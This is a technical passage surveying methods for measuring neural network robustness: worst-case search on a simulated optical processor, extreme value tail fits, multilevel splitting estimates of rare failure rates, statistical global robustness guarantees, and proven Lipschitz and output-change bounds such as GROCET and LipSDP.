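A larger error matters most if it changes a decision. For the heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues calculated the mean pressure over a cross-section of the tube and searched for the device with the largest error in that mean. They had chosen illustrative error thresholds of 1%, 2% and 5% before this search. They tested 39 networks, including nine they had retrained on a more detailed simulation of the hardware.

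In 11 of these networks, none of the 1,000 random devices had a pressure error above 1%, but the search found errors between 1.01% and 1.76%. The rule of 59 did not reveal these errors either, because the largest error among the first 59 random devices was between 0.29% and 0.59%.

Random testing did give a warning in five other networks, where between 0.1% and 0.8% of the 1,000 random devices exceeded the 5% error threshold. The largest of 59 errors was just below the threshold, at 4.5% to 4.9%, while the search reached errors of 6.4% to 6.9%. The rule of 59 still held, since it concerns the 95th percentile and fewer than 5% of devices exceeded the threshold.

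A search can also miss the threshold if it maximizes the wrong quantity. For one network, the device with the largest overall error had a pressure error only 0.46 times the random maximum, while a search for the largest pressure error reached 2.45 times that maximum. Engineers who care about several quantities therefore need a separate search for each.

### Fitted tails that end too early

Roy and colleagues also tested whether extreme value theory could have predicted the errors that the search found. For one network per task, they drew 100,000 random devices and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 1,000 errors above the 99th percentile. The table gives the errors on the 64 samples that the search used.

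| Task | Largest of 1,000 | Largest of 100,000 | Found by search | Fitted shape ξ | Fitted endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 3.03% | 3.41% | 5.41% | −0.030 | above 5.41% |
| Navier–Stokes | 16.7% | 17.9% | **26.2%** | −0.080 | **21.6%** |
| Moving-lid cavity | 1.28% | 1.72% | **2.54%** | −0.104 | **2.06%** |
| Heat exchanger | 0.526% | 0.599% | 1.27% | +0.010 | none |

The largest of 100,000 random errors was 0.47 to 0.68 times the error found by search. For Navier–Stokes and the cavity, the fitted tail ends below an error that the search had found, so both endpoint estimates are too low. The device found by search lies in the cube and the error changes continuously with the settings, so the true endpoint for Navier–Stokes is at least 26.2%.

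The fits were good within the range of the data. The largest error they predicted for 100,000 devices was between 0.94 and 1.01 times the largest observed. With a shape parameter of −0.080, however, the level that one device in 100,000 exceeds is only 42% of the way from the threshold to the fitted endpoint, so the remaining 58% is extrapolated.

**Why a good fit can end too early.** At any practical threshold, the best-fitting shape parameter can differ from its limiting value. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, show this with the Gaussian distribution, which has no endpoint and whose limiting shape is zero. They fitted ten million values above its 99th percentile and obtained a shape of −0.088, which implies a finite endpoint.

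This fitted tail ends about 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, but a true Gaussian variable exceeds that level about once in 25 billion draws. Belzile and Davison found that the fit still matches the true quantiles down to a probability of about one in 10,000 among the values above the threshold. One Gaussian draw in a million exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, and the fit puts that level at 4.65. Comparing the fit with the data would hardly reveal that the endpoint is wrong.

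The sum of 32 contributions behaves in much the same way. By the central limit theorem, its common values are nearly Gaussian, so a fit above the 99th percentile gives a shape near −0.09 and an endpoint at 6.5 standard deviations or slightly less, whereas the true endpoint is 9.8. Close to the worst corner, the probability of coming within t of the maximum is proportional to t^32, so the true shape is −1/32, or −0.031, but random devices do not reach the region where that shape applies. The fitted shape for Navier–Stokes, −0.080, is close to the Gaussian value, so the same effect is a plausible explanation for its low endpoint, though Roy and colleagues did not test this.

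Sampling error also contributes. With 1,000 excesses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.03. The Navier–Stokes figures imply a threshold near 15.2%, so a shape of about −0.047 would raise the endpoint to the error found by search. Varying the fitted shape by two standard errors in either direction gives endpoints from roughly 19% to 38%. The error found by search therefore rules out the point estimate but falls within this interval, which is too wide to be of much use.

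The threshold also affects which fitted tails end below the error found by search. With the threshold at the 98th percentile, the tail for the heat exchanger does too. At the 99.5th percentile, only the tail for the cavity does. When Roy and colleagues resampled their data and refitted the tails at the 99th percentile, between 17.5% and 92% of the fits ended below the error found by search, depending on the task.

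Even the fits that allow an error as large as the one found by search give very different estimates of how rare it is. For the heat exchanger, the fit above the 99th percentile puts the number of random devices needed to reach that error at about 9 × 10^15, compared with about 2 × 10^10 for the fit above the 99.5th percentile. GEV fits to the maxima of 100 blocks of 1,000 devices were even more erratic, and Roy and colleagues discarded them.

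The same problem could affect CLEVER, which divides by a fitted endpoint. If the endpoint for the gradient norm were too low by the same factor as the one for Navier–Stokes, the score would be 21% too high.

### How far the result carries

The largest error found by the search is only a lower bound on the true worst case, which could be much higher. Two of the search methods were still improving when their budgets ran out. Roy and colleagues also repeated the search on a smaller set of devices, in which all layers share the same crosstalk and extinction ratio. The full cube contains every device in this set, yet the second search found a slightly larger error in 12 of 24 networks, by up to 1.2%, so the first search had missed the maximum in those networks.

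Roy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error for two Darcy networks. When they shrank every tolerance to 0.5% of its normal size, the bound was within 9% of the highest error found. With tolerances at full size, the bound was more than 600 million times the highest error found.

The size of the gap between random testing and search depends on assumptions about the hardware. The tolerances are representative values, not measurements from a real processor. With all tolerances at a quarter of their normal size, the error found by search was 1.04 to 1.31 times the worst error among 200 random devices in the nine networks tested. At twice the normal size, the ratio was 1.66 to 2.94. Uniform sampling is only a convention, since manufacturing errors may cluster near the centre of their range or vary together. The simulation also leaves out many optical effects, and nobody has yet tested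 whether the results hold on a physical device.

Roy and colleagues argue that a tolerance that serves as a guarantee must cover every permitted combination of settings, including the worst, because the settings of a finished device are fixed and unknown rather than random. This argument is convincing for 32 settings such as focus and alignment, because a systematic fault can push several of them in the same direction.

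It is weaker for millions of independent errors. In an early version of the simulation, Roy and colleagues searched over 2.88 million errors in individual mask pixels. Twenty random draws raised a network's error from 2.01% to at most 2.10%, but the search raised it to 48.9%. In the additive model with equal slopes, the worst combination of that many independent errors would be about 2,900 standard deviations above the mean. Roy and colleagues do not consider such a coordinated pattern a physical tolerance and recommend treating pixel errors statistically.

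*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) takes the opposite view of a similar case, chips that store a network's weights in imperfect memory cells. A search over small, bounded changes to the weights drove the error close to 100%, and the paper describes such combinations of changes as rare but plausible. If the cells vary independently, as the usual noise model assumes, the worst combination is extremely unlikely to occur by chance in a network with very many weights. The search result then matters mainly if a common cause or an attacker can change many weights together.

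## Estimating the fraction of inputs that fail

The searches on the simulated optical network looked for the worst device, however rare. If disturbances occur by chance, a tester may care more about the fraction of permitted inputs that fail. By the zero-hits rule, a tester needs 30 billion random draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in ten billion fails. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for particle transmission problems, can estimate fractions this small from far fewer evaluations.

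### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. It needs a distribution of inputs and a failure score s(x) that is zero or positive exactly when x fails. For an image x₀ with the label c, a natural score is

s(x) = max { f_j(x) − f_c(x) : j ≠ c },

the lead of the strongest other class over c. The distribution can be uniform over all images within ε of x₀. A score of −8 means that class c is still 8 ahead.

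Few random inputs reach a score of zero, but many reach a somewhat higher score than the average. With rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, the failure probability is a product of larger probabilities:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from the distribution and compute their scores.
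2. Set the next threshold at the score that the best tenth of the particles reach, or at zero if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles at or above the threshold.
4. Discard the other particles and copy survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each particle by M Metropolis–Hastings steps that never take it below the threshold.
6. Return to step 2 unless the threshold has reached zero.

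For a uniform distribution and symmetric proposals, the method accepts a particle's proposed move if the new point is permitted and its score is at least the threshold. The moves spread the copies out, so they again resemble a random sample of the inputs above the threshold. The target distribution stays fixed during each round, so the balance argument for Metropolis–Hastings applies here, unlike in GEVMCMC.

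Suppose a tester uses 10,000 particles. In the first round, the best 1,000 score at least −8.1, so the first threshold is −8.1 and the first factor is 0.1. If ten rounds each contribute a factor of 0.1, the estimate is 0.1^10 = 10^−10. The last factor can be larger. If 1,600 of the 10,000 particles fail in the tenth round, the last factor is 0.16 and the estimate is 0.1^9 × 0.16 = 1.6 × 10^−10.

With 1,000 moves per particle in each round, this takes about 10^8 evaluations. A plain sample of 10^10 draws would contain one failure on average, and none with probability 37%. If the particles were independent after each set of moves, the relative standard error of the splitting estimate would be √(10 × 9/10,000), or 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 10^12 draws for the same precision. In practice, copies of the same survivor remain correlated, so the splitting estimate is less precise than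 this formula implies.

### Agreement with plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network can fail and the other 328 cannot. Splitting found a failing input for each of the 172, whereas plain sampling with 10^10 draws found none for eight of them. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling, the two estimates agreed. Both methods returned zero for the other 328 properties. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, and a plain run took 3 minutes.

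The estimates also agreed on image classifiers. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the comparison used up to five billion plain draws per estimate. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, and the particles needed more moves to reach similar accuracy. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, 300 particles were enough to match the result of five million plain draws.

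These comparisons cannot check the smallest estimates, because plain sampling finds no failures in those cases. Webb and colleagues relied on longer walks and repeated runs instead. Thirty runs gave almost identical results, so the random error is small, but the results could be just as close if every run missed the same failing region.

Later work makes the method more efficient or its conclusions more formal. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use splitting to test whether the failure probability is below a critical level, and derive guarantees for finite sample sizes. Webb and colleagues suggested using gradients to move the particles, and *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) presents an estimator that uses gradients.

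### When no failure turns up

If a network cannot fail, the thresholds keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm and return zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, P_min. A returned zero means that the estimate is below P_min. It does not prove that no input fails, and it is not a confidence limit like the one from the zero-hits rule, because it depends on how well the particles explored the region.

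The function h on the unit ball in 784 dimensions, with its hidden cone, shows what splitting can and cannot find. Suppose a point fails if h exceeds 1. The failing points all lie within 0.449 of the centre and make up a fraction 10^−272 of the ball. Since h rises steadily toward the centre, the particles would reach them in about 273 rounds if P_min were small enough. With the P_min of e^−250 (about 10^−109) that Webb and colleagues used in one experiment, the algorithm would stop after about 109 rounds and return an estimate of zero. For any practical P_min, splitting would miss a narrower cone of radius 0.1 with its tip 0.5 from the centre, because the particles would gather around the centre.

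In that experiment, Webb and colleagues estimated the failing fraction around 50 test images as an MNIST network was trained against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. For perturbations of up to 0.2, the fraction fell during training, but for 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The share of images with an estimate of zero is an upper bound on the share with no failing perturbation, because splitting can miss failures but does not report false ones. A proof method gives a lower bound on the same share, but the one Webb and colleagues tried ran out of memory for perturbations of 0.2 and 0.3.

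### Robustness of confident predictions

Splitting around one image gives information only about that image. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead sample images from a distribution and ask what share of them has an adversarial example nearby. No classifier is robust close to its decision boundaries, so they require robustness only of confident predictions.

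Let conf(x) be the probability that the softmax assigns to the predicted class, and rad(x) the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. A classifier is globally robust at radius r and confidence κ if rad(x) ≥ r for every input with conf(x) ≥ κ. This definition exempts inputs with lower confidence, much as the definition by Leino and colleagues exempts abstentions.

For example, the one-feature classifier from the section on GEVMCMC passes the score 0.932x − 0.647 through a sigmoid. For x between 0 and 1, its confidence never exceeds 0.66, so it meets the requirement at κ = 0.9 for any radius because no input reaches κ. Multiplying the score by 100 does not move the decision boundary, but it gives inputs only 0.024 from the boundary a confidence of 0.9. The same κ can therefore impose very different requirements on two networks, and a guarantee means little unless a reasonable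 share of inputs reaches κ.

**How an ε-net gives a sample size.** Blohm and colleagues allow a small share of confident inputs to violate the requirement. They draw n independent images, measure rad and conf for each, and plot each image as a point with these two coordinates. For a given r and κ, the violations lie in the quadrant where rad is below r and conf is at least κ. The sample is an ε-net if it has at least one point in every such quadrant whose probability is η or more. (η is usually written ε, but ε stands for a distance elsewhere in this text.) If the sample is an ε-net, any quadrant with no sampled points has a probability below η.

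A random sample is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − γ if

(2n)² · 2^(−ηn/2) ≤ γ (1 − e^(−ηn/8)).

The exponent 2 in (2n)² is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the quadrants, the largest number of points from which quadrants can pick out every possible subset. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula because the quadrants lie in a plane whatever the image size. With η = 10^−4 and γ = 0.005, the formula gives a sample size of 989,534 images. If the tester fixed a single r and κ in advance, about 53,000 would be enough under the zero-hits rule. The larger sample covers all values of r and κ at once, so the tester can choose them after seeing the results.

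The guarantee concerns the share of violations among confident inputs, so its bound is η divided by the share of inputs that are confident. Blohm and colleagues consider only values of κ that at least 1% of inputs reach, and estimate from the same sample how high κ can go. This estimate has another 0.5% probability of failing. With 99% probability over the draw of the sample, the following then holds for every r and every permitted κ: if the sample contains no violation, fewer than 10^−4/0.01 = 1% of the inputs with confidence at least κ have an adversarial example closer than r.

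For each κ, the largest r that the sample supports is the smallest radius among the sampled images with confidence at least κ. Suppose four sampled images have confidences 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 and radii 0.004, 0.010, 0.008 and 0.020. The supported radius at κ = 0.80 is 0.008, because the third image has a higher confidence than the second but a smaller radius. Someone with a new image can look up the radius for its confidence in a table of these values. If the table has 46 steps, the probability that a new image's radius is smaller than its table entry is below 46η, or 0.46%.

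### What the certification tests covered

Blohm and colleagues tested 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters, half of them adversarially trained. They measured the radii with PGD and with auto_LiRPA, a proof-based tool. PGD gives the distance to the closest adversarial example it finds, so the true radius can be smaller. The guarantee then covers only adversarial examples that PGD would find, and gradient masking can make it too optimistic. The radii from auto_LiRPA are certain to be safe but take longer to compute. For the auto_LiRPA runs, they used 31,635 images and accepted a limit of 5% instead of 1%.

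The sampled images were copies of held-out training images with Gaussian noise added. A held-out set had about 10,000 images, so a sample of 989,534 contains roughly a hundred noisy copies of each image. The formal guarantee applies to this noisy distribution. Blohm and colleagues also prove a version for a different distribution, where the limit is (η + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). Here p_min is the 1% from above, and Λ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of images. With Λ = 0.001 the limit rises from 1% to 12%, and with Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%. Real images have 8-bit pixel values, which continuous noise almost never produces exactly. Unless the noisy images are rounded, Λ is therefore practically 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee for real images.

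Tests on real images are therefore more informative. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on 10,000 unseen test images were consistent with the guarantees. The other 19 runs are 8% of the total, although the guarantee should fail in about 1% at most. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the excess to differences between the noisy samples and the test images. They count 5 violations in the 180 runs that remain after leaving out two groups of 25 with many violations, but excluding the worst groups after seeing the results makes the rest look better. The violations were small, with at most 1.7% of confident test images falling below the supported radius where the limit was 1%. At the highest permitted confidence, only about 100 test images remain, so two images are enough to exceed the limit.

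Larger networks don't require more sampled images, but each radius takes longer to compute. An average run took less than a minute for the smallest network with PGD and about five hours for the largest.

### Tolerating rare failures around each image

An image violates the requirement of Blohm and colleagues if it has even one adversarial example within r. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* instead accepts an image if the fraction of its perturbations that change the label is at most t, and reports the share of acceptable images for each t. The images come from a program that generates handwritten characters, so they are meaningful and unlimited in number.

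Running multilevel splitting on every image would take too long, so the method draws 200 random perturbations of each image and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the failure score. If the scores were normally distributed, the failing fraction would be the standard normal tail probability beyond −μ/σ, for instance 10^−10 when the mean lies 6.4 standard deviations below zero. The method then runs splitting on a subset of the images and uses linear regression on a logarithmic scale to correct these predictions. The table shows the percentage of acceptable images, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions. Each method had about two hours per repetition.

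| Method | Images | t = 10^−5 | t = 10^−10 | t = 10^−15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7 ± 4.5 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Splitting on every image | 70 | 94.9 ± 2.7 | 87.6 ± 3.5 | 76.4 ± 4.7 |
| Splitting on 60 images, regression for the rest | 800 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 2.8 |

About a quarter of the characters have a failing fraction above 10^−15, but only a twentieth have one above 10^−5. Plain sampling with 100,000 perturbations per image could not reveal this difference. The paper treats the regression method's smaller spread as greater accuracy because it considers all three methods unbiased. But the regression assumes a linear relation, so its lack of bias is doubtful. At t = 10^−15 the two averages differ by 2.9 points, or about three standard errors if the repetitions were independent, so at least one method probably has a small bias.

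In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) remove the threshold t by measuring the probability that the network labels a randomly drawn image correctly after a random perturbation. To find a lower bound, they test whether at most a share κ of each image's perturbations fail, with error level α, and combine the results across images. With their default of 0.1 for both parameters, the lower bound cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.9/1.1 = 74%, even if every image passes. Smaller values allow higher bounds, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached 90.6%.

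A tester could estimate the same average more simply by applying one random perturbation to each of 10,000 random test images. If the network labels 9,500 of them correctly, the 95% lower confidence limit is 94.6%. But rare failures barely change this average. If one in ten billion perturbations of each image causes an error, the average falls by only 10^−10, even though every image has an adversarial example.

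### The same fraction with any worst case

The failing fraction measures how many inputs exceed a threshold, but not by how much. For example, a network could take inputs between 0 and 1 and output zero except for one triangular spike of height H. If an input fails when its output exceeds 1, the failing inputs cover a share 1 − 1/H of the spike's base. With a base of width 10^−10/(1 − 1/H), the failing fraction is exactly 10^−10. For ε = 0.01, S(ε) equals H, because the peak is less than 0.01 away from a point beside the spike, where the output is zero. The failing fraction is therefore the same whether S(ε) is 2, 100 or a million.

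The same applies to fractions of pairs. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates how often the network's confidence in a class changes by less than 0.07 between an image of that class and a random input within 0.04 of it in the ℓ∞ norm. For a CIFAR-10 network, the estimates ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Even for airplanes, about one random pair in 1,100 has a larger change, and the score does not measure how large. The method also assumes that confidence scores are normally distributed, and its error tolerance of 5 percentage points is much larger than the differences between the classes.

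### Random noise and deliberate search

The fraction is the right quantity when inputs vary at random in practice. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings per second and its noise follows the distribution used in the test, a failing fraction of 10^−10 means about three failures a year. An engineer can compare this number with the failure rates of other parts. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) argues that worst-case measures are inappropriate for such random perturbations. For settings without an attacker, *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes requiring the ratio of output change to input change to stay below a limit for all but a small share of close pairs of inputs.

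An attacker can succeed even when failures are rare. Suppose each of 784 pixels can change by up to ε, and the margin of the correct class falls by w for every unit a pixel moves in its harmful direction. Uniform random changes alter the margin with a standard deviation of wε√(784/3), or about 16wε. If they change the label once in ten billion draws, the margin must be about 6.4 standard deviations, or 103wε. An attacker who moves every pixel in its harmful direction by a distance a lowers the margin by 784wa, so a = 0.13ε is enough. For ε = 0.1, random noise almost never changes the label, but moving every pixel just over 0.013 in its harmful direction always does, and a single PGD step of that size would find this change.

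Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failing input may matter more than how common failures are, and that their method may miss failures that occupy less than P_min of the region. The guarantee by Blohm and colleagues offers more protection, because it covers an attacker who searches around a randomly drawn image, provided the measured radii are correct. But an attacker who can also choose the starting image can pick one of the 1% of confident images that the guarantee leaves out, or one on which the network is not confident.

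## Proving an upper bound on the output change

A certificate is a proof that the output change never exceeds a stated value, even in cases too rare for random testing to find. The proof requires information about the network at untested inputs, which can come from the weights or from a Lipschitz constant known in advance.

### Two copies of one network

S(ε) is the largest difference between the outputs of two copies of the network, one given x and the other given x′. A tester can calculate it by solving an optimization problem with linear constraints and one on/off variable for each ReLU in each copy, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) reports that exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

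Faster methods calculate a value that may exceed S(ε) but never falls below it. The simplest finds the output range of each copy separately, but this ignores that x and x′ are close together. Wang, Huang and Zhu therefore track the range of each neuron's value and the range of the difference between its values in the two copies. Their method certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours.

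Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, developed this into GROCET, which runs on graphics cards and tracks only the differences. It relies on a simple property of the ReLU. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δ, its output changes by some amount D between 0 and Δ. D is 0 if the unit stays off, Δ if it stays on, and something in between if it switches. If Δ can be anywhere from −u to u, then D lies between two parallel lines:

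½Δ − ½u ≤ D ≤ ½Δ + ½u.

GROCET works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with these lines. This gives a linear bound on the output change in terms of the input difference, and the bound's maximum over all differences up to ε is easy to calculate.

### A bound worked by hand

Wang, Huang and Zhu illustrate their method with a network that has two hidden neurons:

a = x₁ + 0.5x₂, b = −0.5x₁ + x₂, f = ReLU( ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) ).

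Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The network is small enough that we can find S(ε) directly. The network is steepest where a > b > 0. In that region, f = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so S(0.1) is at most 0.2. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) give outputs of 0.5 and 0.7, so S(0.1) is exactly 0.2.

A larger network has too many linear regions to list, so the bound has to be computed layer by layer. If the two copies are treated separately, each hidden value lies between 0 and 1.5, and so does the output. The bound on the output change is then 1.5, which is too large to be useful here.

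Tracking differences gives a much tighter bound. Each of a and b changes by at most 0.15, and so do their ReLUs. The difference between the two ReLUs therefore changes by at most 0.3, and the final ReLU cannot enlarge that change, so the bound is 0.3.

The parallel lines also take into account that a and b depend on the same inputs. With u = 0.15, ReLU(a) changes by at most ½Δa + 0.075, and ReLU(b) changes by at least ½Δb − 0.075. Their difference therefore rises by at most

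½(Δa − Δb) + 0.15 = 0.75Δx₁ − 0.25Δx₂ + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

Swapping x and x′ turns a rise into a fall, so the same limit applies in both directions. (Wang, Huang and Zhu get 0.275 because they use the cruder limit of 0.3 for the input of the final ReLU.)

The remaining error arises because the lines allow a ReLU's output to change by 0.075 even if its input does not change at all. GROCET reduces this error by splitting the problem according to the sign of a difference. If Δa ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) rises by at most Δa, and the bound becomes

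Δa − ½Δb + 0.075 = 1.25Δx₁ + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

If Δa ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) does not increase, and the bound is −½Δb + 0.075 ≤ 0.15. The overall bound is the larger of the two cases' bounds, 0.2, so a single split gives the exact value of S(0.1).

Splitting does not always close the gap. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Its output z is always zero because y is never negative. A method that tracks only differences still allows a change of up to a million times ε, however often it splits. Tracking values as well would show that the second ReLU never switches on.

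GROCET also does not use the biases (the constants added in each layer) or the limits of Ω. Its bound is therefore a proven Lipschitz constant multiplied by ε.

### Proven bounds and attacks on five networks

Wang and colleagues tested GROCET on five image classifiers and compared its bounds with those of the earlier method and with the largest changes that PGD found. The limit on the input change was 2/255 per pixel for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for the first of the two outputs they report for each network.

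| Network | ReLU neurons | Found by PGD | Earlier method | GROCET | GROCET bound ÷ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 1,416 | 0.347 | 0.578 (4.8 h) | 0.446 (0.3 h) | 1.3 |
| MNIST 2 | 3,872 | 0.453 | 0.874 (3.3 h) | 0.718 (1.3 h) | 1.6 |
| MNIST 3 | 5,824 | 0.519 | 1.521 (3.5 h) | 1.412 (2.8 h) | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 4 | 6,352 | 0.817 | 291 (5.7 h) | 261 (1 h) | 319 |
| CIFAR-10 5 | 10,816 | 1.136 | 1,287 (31 h) | 848 (28 h) | 746 |

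For the smallest network, S(ε) lies between 0.347 and 0.446, which is narrow enough to be useful. For the largest, it lies between 1.136 and 848. Part of the gap may come from the attack, because PGD started only from images in the data set, while S(ε) covers pairs anywhere in Ω. But on CIFAR-10, most of the gap is probably due to the proven bound being loose. The fourth network has only 9% more neurons than the third, and PGD found similar changes on both, yet the bound is 185 times as high. The error from each ReLU passes through all the later layers, whose weights can magnify it.

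Once computed, global bounds can also certify individual predictions without further optimization. On the smallest MNIST network, the bounds for the two reported outputs are 0.446 and 0.398, so the difference between them can change by at most 0.844. If one output exceeds the other by more than that, no permitted perturbation can reverse their order.

Because GROCET's bound is a differentiable function of the weights, training can also reduce it directly. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, adding the bound to the training loss lowered it from 848 to 56, but test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, since accuracy on the training images rose from 71% to 88%. On the second MNIST network, the same training raised test accuracy by one percentage point and left the bounds at a similar level.

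### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also splits on the signs of differences. Its tool, SABRE, checks whether S(ε) is at most a given δ. A network can have thousands of neurons and each split can double the number of cases, so SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the bound and chooses the most promising one. On 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, it solved more, and faster, than methods that split on the values of individual neurons. It can still fail to prove a true bound, because knowing the sign of every difference does not determine which neurons are on.

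Verification is harder if the guarantee covers only confident predictions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier verifiers for such guarantees could handle networks of at most tens of neurons, while verifiers for single images handle thousands. It presents a faster method that uses a new way to enclose the differences between two copies of the network.

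Other methods compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. Since S(ε) ≤ Lε, multiplying that bound by ε gives an upper bound on S(ε) for every ε. Luo and colleagues note that finding L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks.

The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. Kuang and colleagues cite cases in which this product was between a hundred and more than 10^20 times too high. LipSDP gives much tighter bounds. Like GROCET, it uses the fact that D lies between 0 and Δ for a ReLU, but in the form of the inequality D(D − Δ) ≤ 0. It combines these inequalities for all neurons in one large convex optimization problem.

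That problem grows with the depth of the network, so newer methods try to make it smaller. ECLipsE solves it layer by layer, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that its bounds are almost as tight as LipSDP's. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues and keeps the optimal bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows a separate slope range for each neuron, which helps when the inputs lie in a limited region where many neurons stay on or off.

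On an MNIST network with three layers of width 100, the simple product of the layers' stretching factors gave a bound of 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the product. Kuang and colleagues searched for the numbers that make the product smallest and reached a bound of 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

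Methods that ignore biases can give very loose bounds. An example is the sum of 100 units tanh(x + bᵢ), where tanh is an S-shaped function with a maximum slope of 1. If all the biases are equal, the slope of the sum reaches 100. If they are far apart, only one unit is steep at a time, and the slope stays close to 1. A method that ignores the biases has to return at least 100 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues prove that this effect can make the bound too high by a factor proportional to the width of a layer, and that these factors can multiply across layers.

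A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that attackers could exploit such errors in earlier certifiers. One common weakness is power iteration, which estimates a layer's stretching factor by repeatedly applying its weight matrix to a vector. No vector stretches by more than the true factor, so the estimate is too low if the process stops early. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and formally verified its code.

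### Certificates from evaluations

A tester who cannot read the weights can still certify a maximum if a Lipschitz constant is known. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, determined how many evaluations this takes for any function f on a d-dimensional domain. One of the algorithms they analyse works as follows:

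1. Divide the domain into cells and evaluate f at the centre of each.
2. Give each cell an upper limit, which is the value at its centre plus L times the cell's radius.
3. Divide the cell with the highest limit into smaller cells and evaluate f at their centres.
4. Stop when the highest limit exceeds the best value found by at most η.

The best value found is then certainly within η of the maximum. The number of evaluations is roughly proportional to

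L^d ∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + η)^d,

where the integral runs over the domain. An evaluation that lies far below the maximum rules out a large ball around it, because f would need a long distance to climb back up. The radius of that ball is (max f − f(x) + η)/L, so its volume is proportional to the d-th power of this radius, and the integral counts how many such balls are needed to cover the domain.

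Bachoc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better if L is larger than the function's true Lipschitz constant. Their lower bound contains the same integral and differs only by a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on d and on how far L exceeds the true constant.

The table shows how fast the integral, divided by the volume of the domain, grows for η = 0.1. It compares a constant function with the earlier example g(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² on the unit ball.

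| Dimension d | Constant function | g(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 9 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 790 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 784 | 10^784 | 7 × 10^157 |

These figures leave out L^d and the other constants, which also depend exponentially on d, so they are not counts of evaluations. They still show that a constant function is the hardest to certify. Any single evaluation finds its maximum, but the tester has to search the whole domain to rule out a hidden bump. The function g is easier to certify because its values are far below its peak on most of the ball.

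A tester who knows L can bound S(ε) by Lε without evaluating the network. Improving on that bound may take an enormous number of evaluations. Suppose the domain is the unit cube, ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and every evaluation has returned the same output. If some point is at least 0.1 from every evaluated input, the network could have a cone of slope L there, and its output would change by Lε between the cone's tip and a point ε away. To rule this out, the tester has to cover the cube with boxes of side 0.2 centered on the evaluated inputs, which takes at least 5^d evaluations in d dimensions. This minimum is 25 in two dimensions and about 10^548 for an MNIST image.

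### The missing constant

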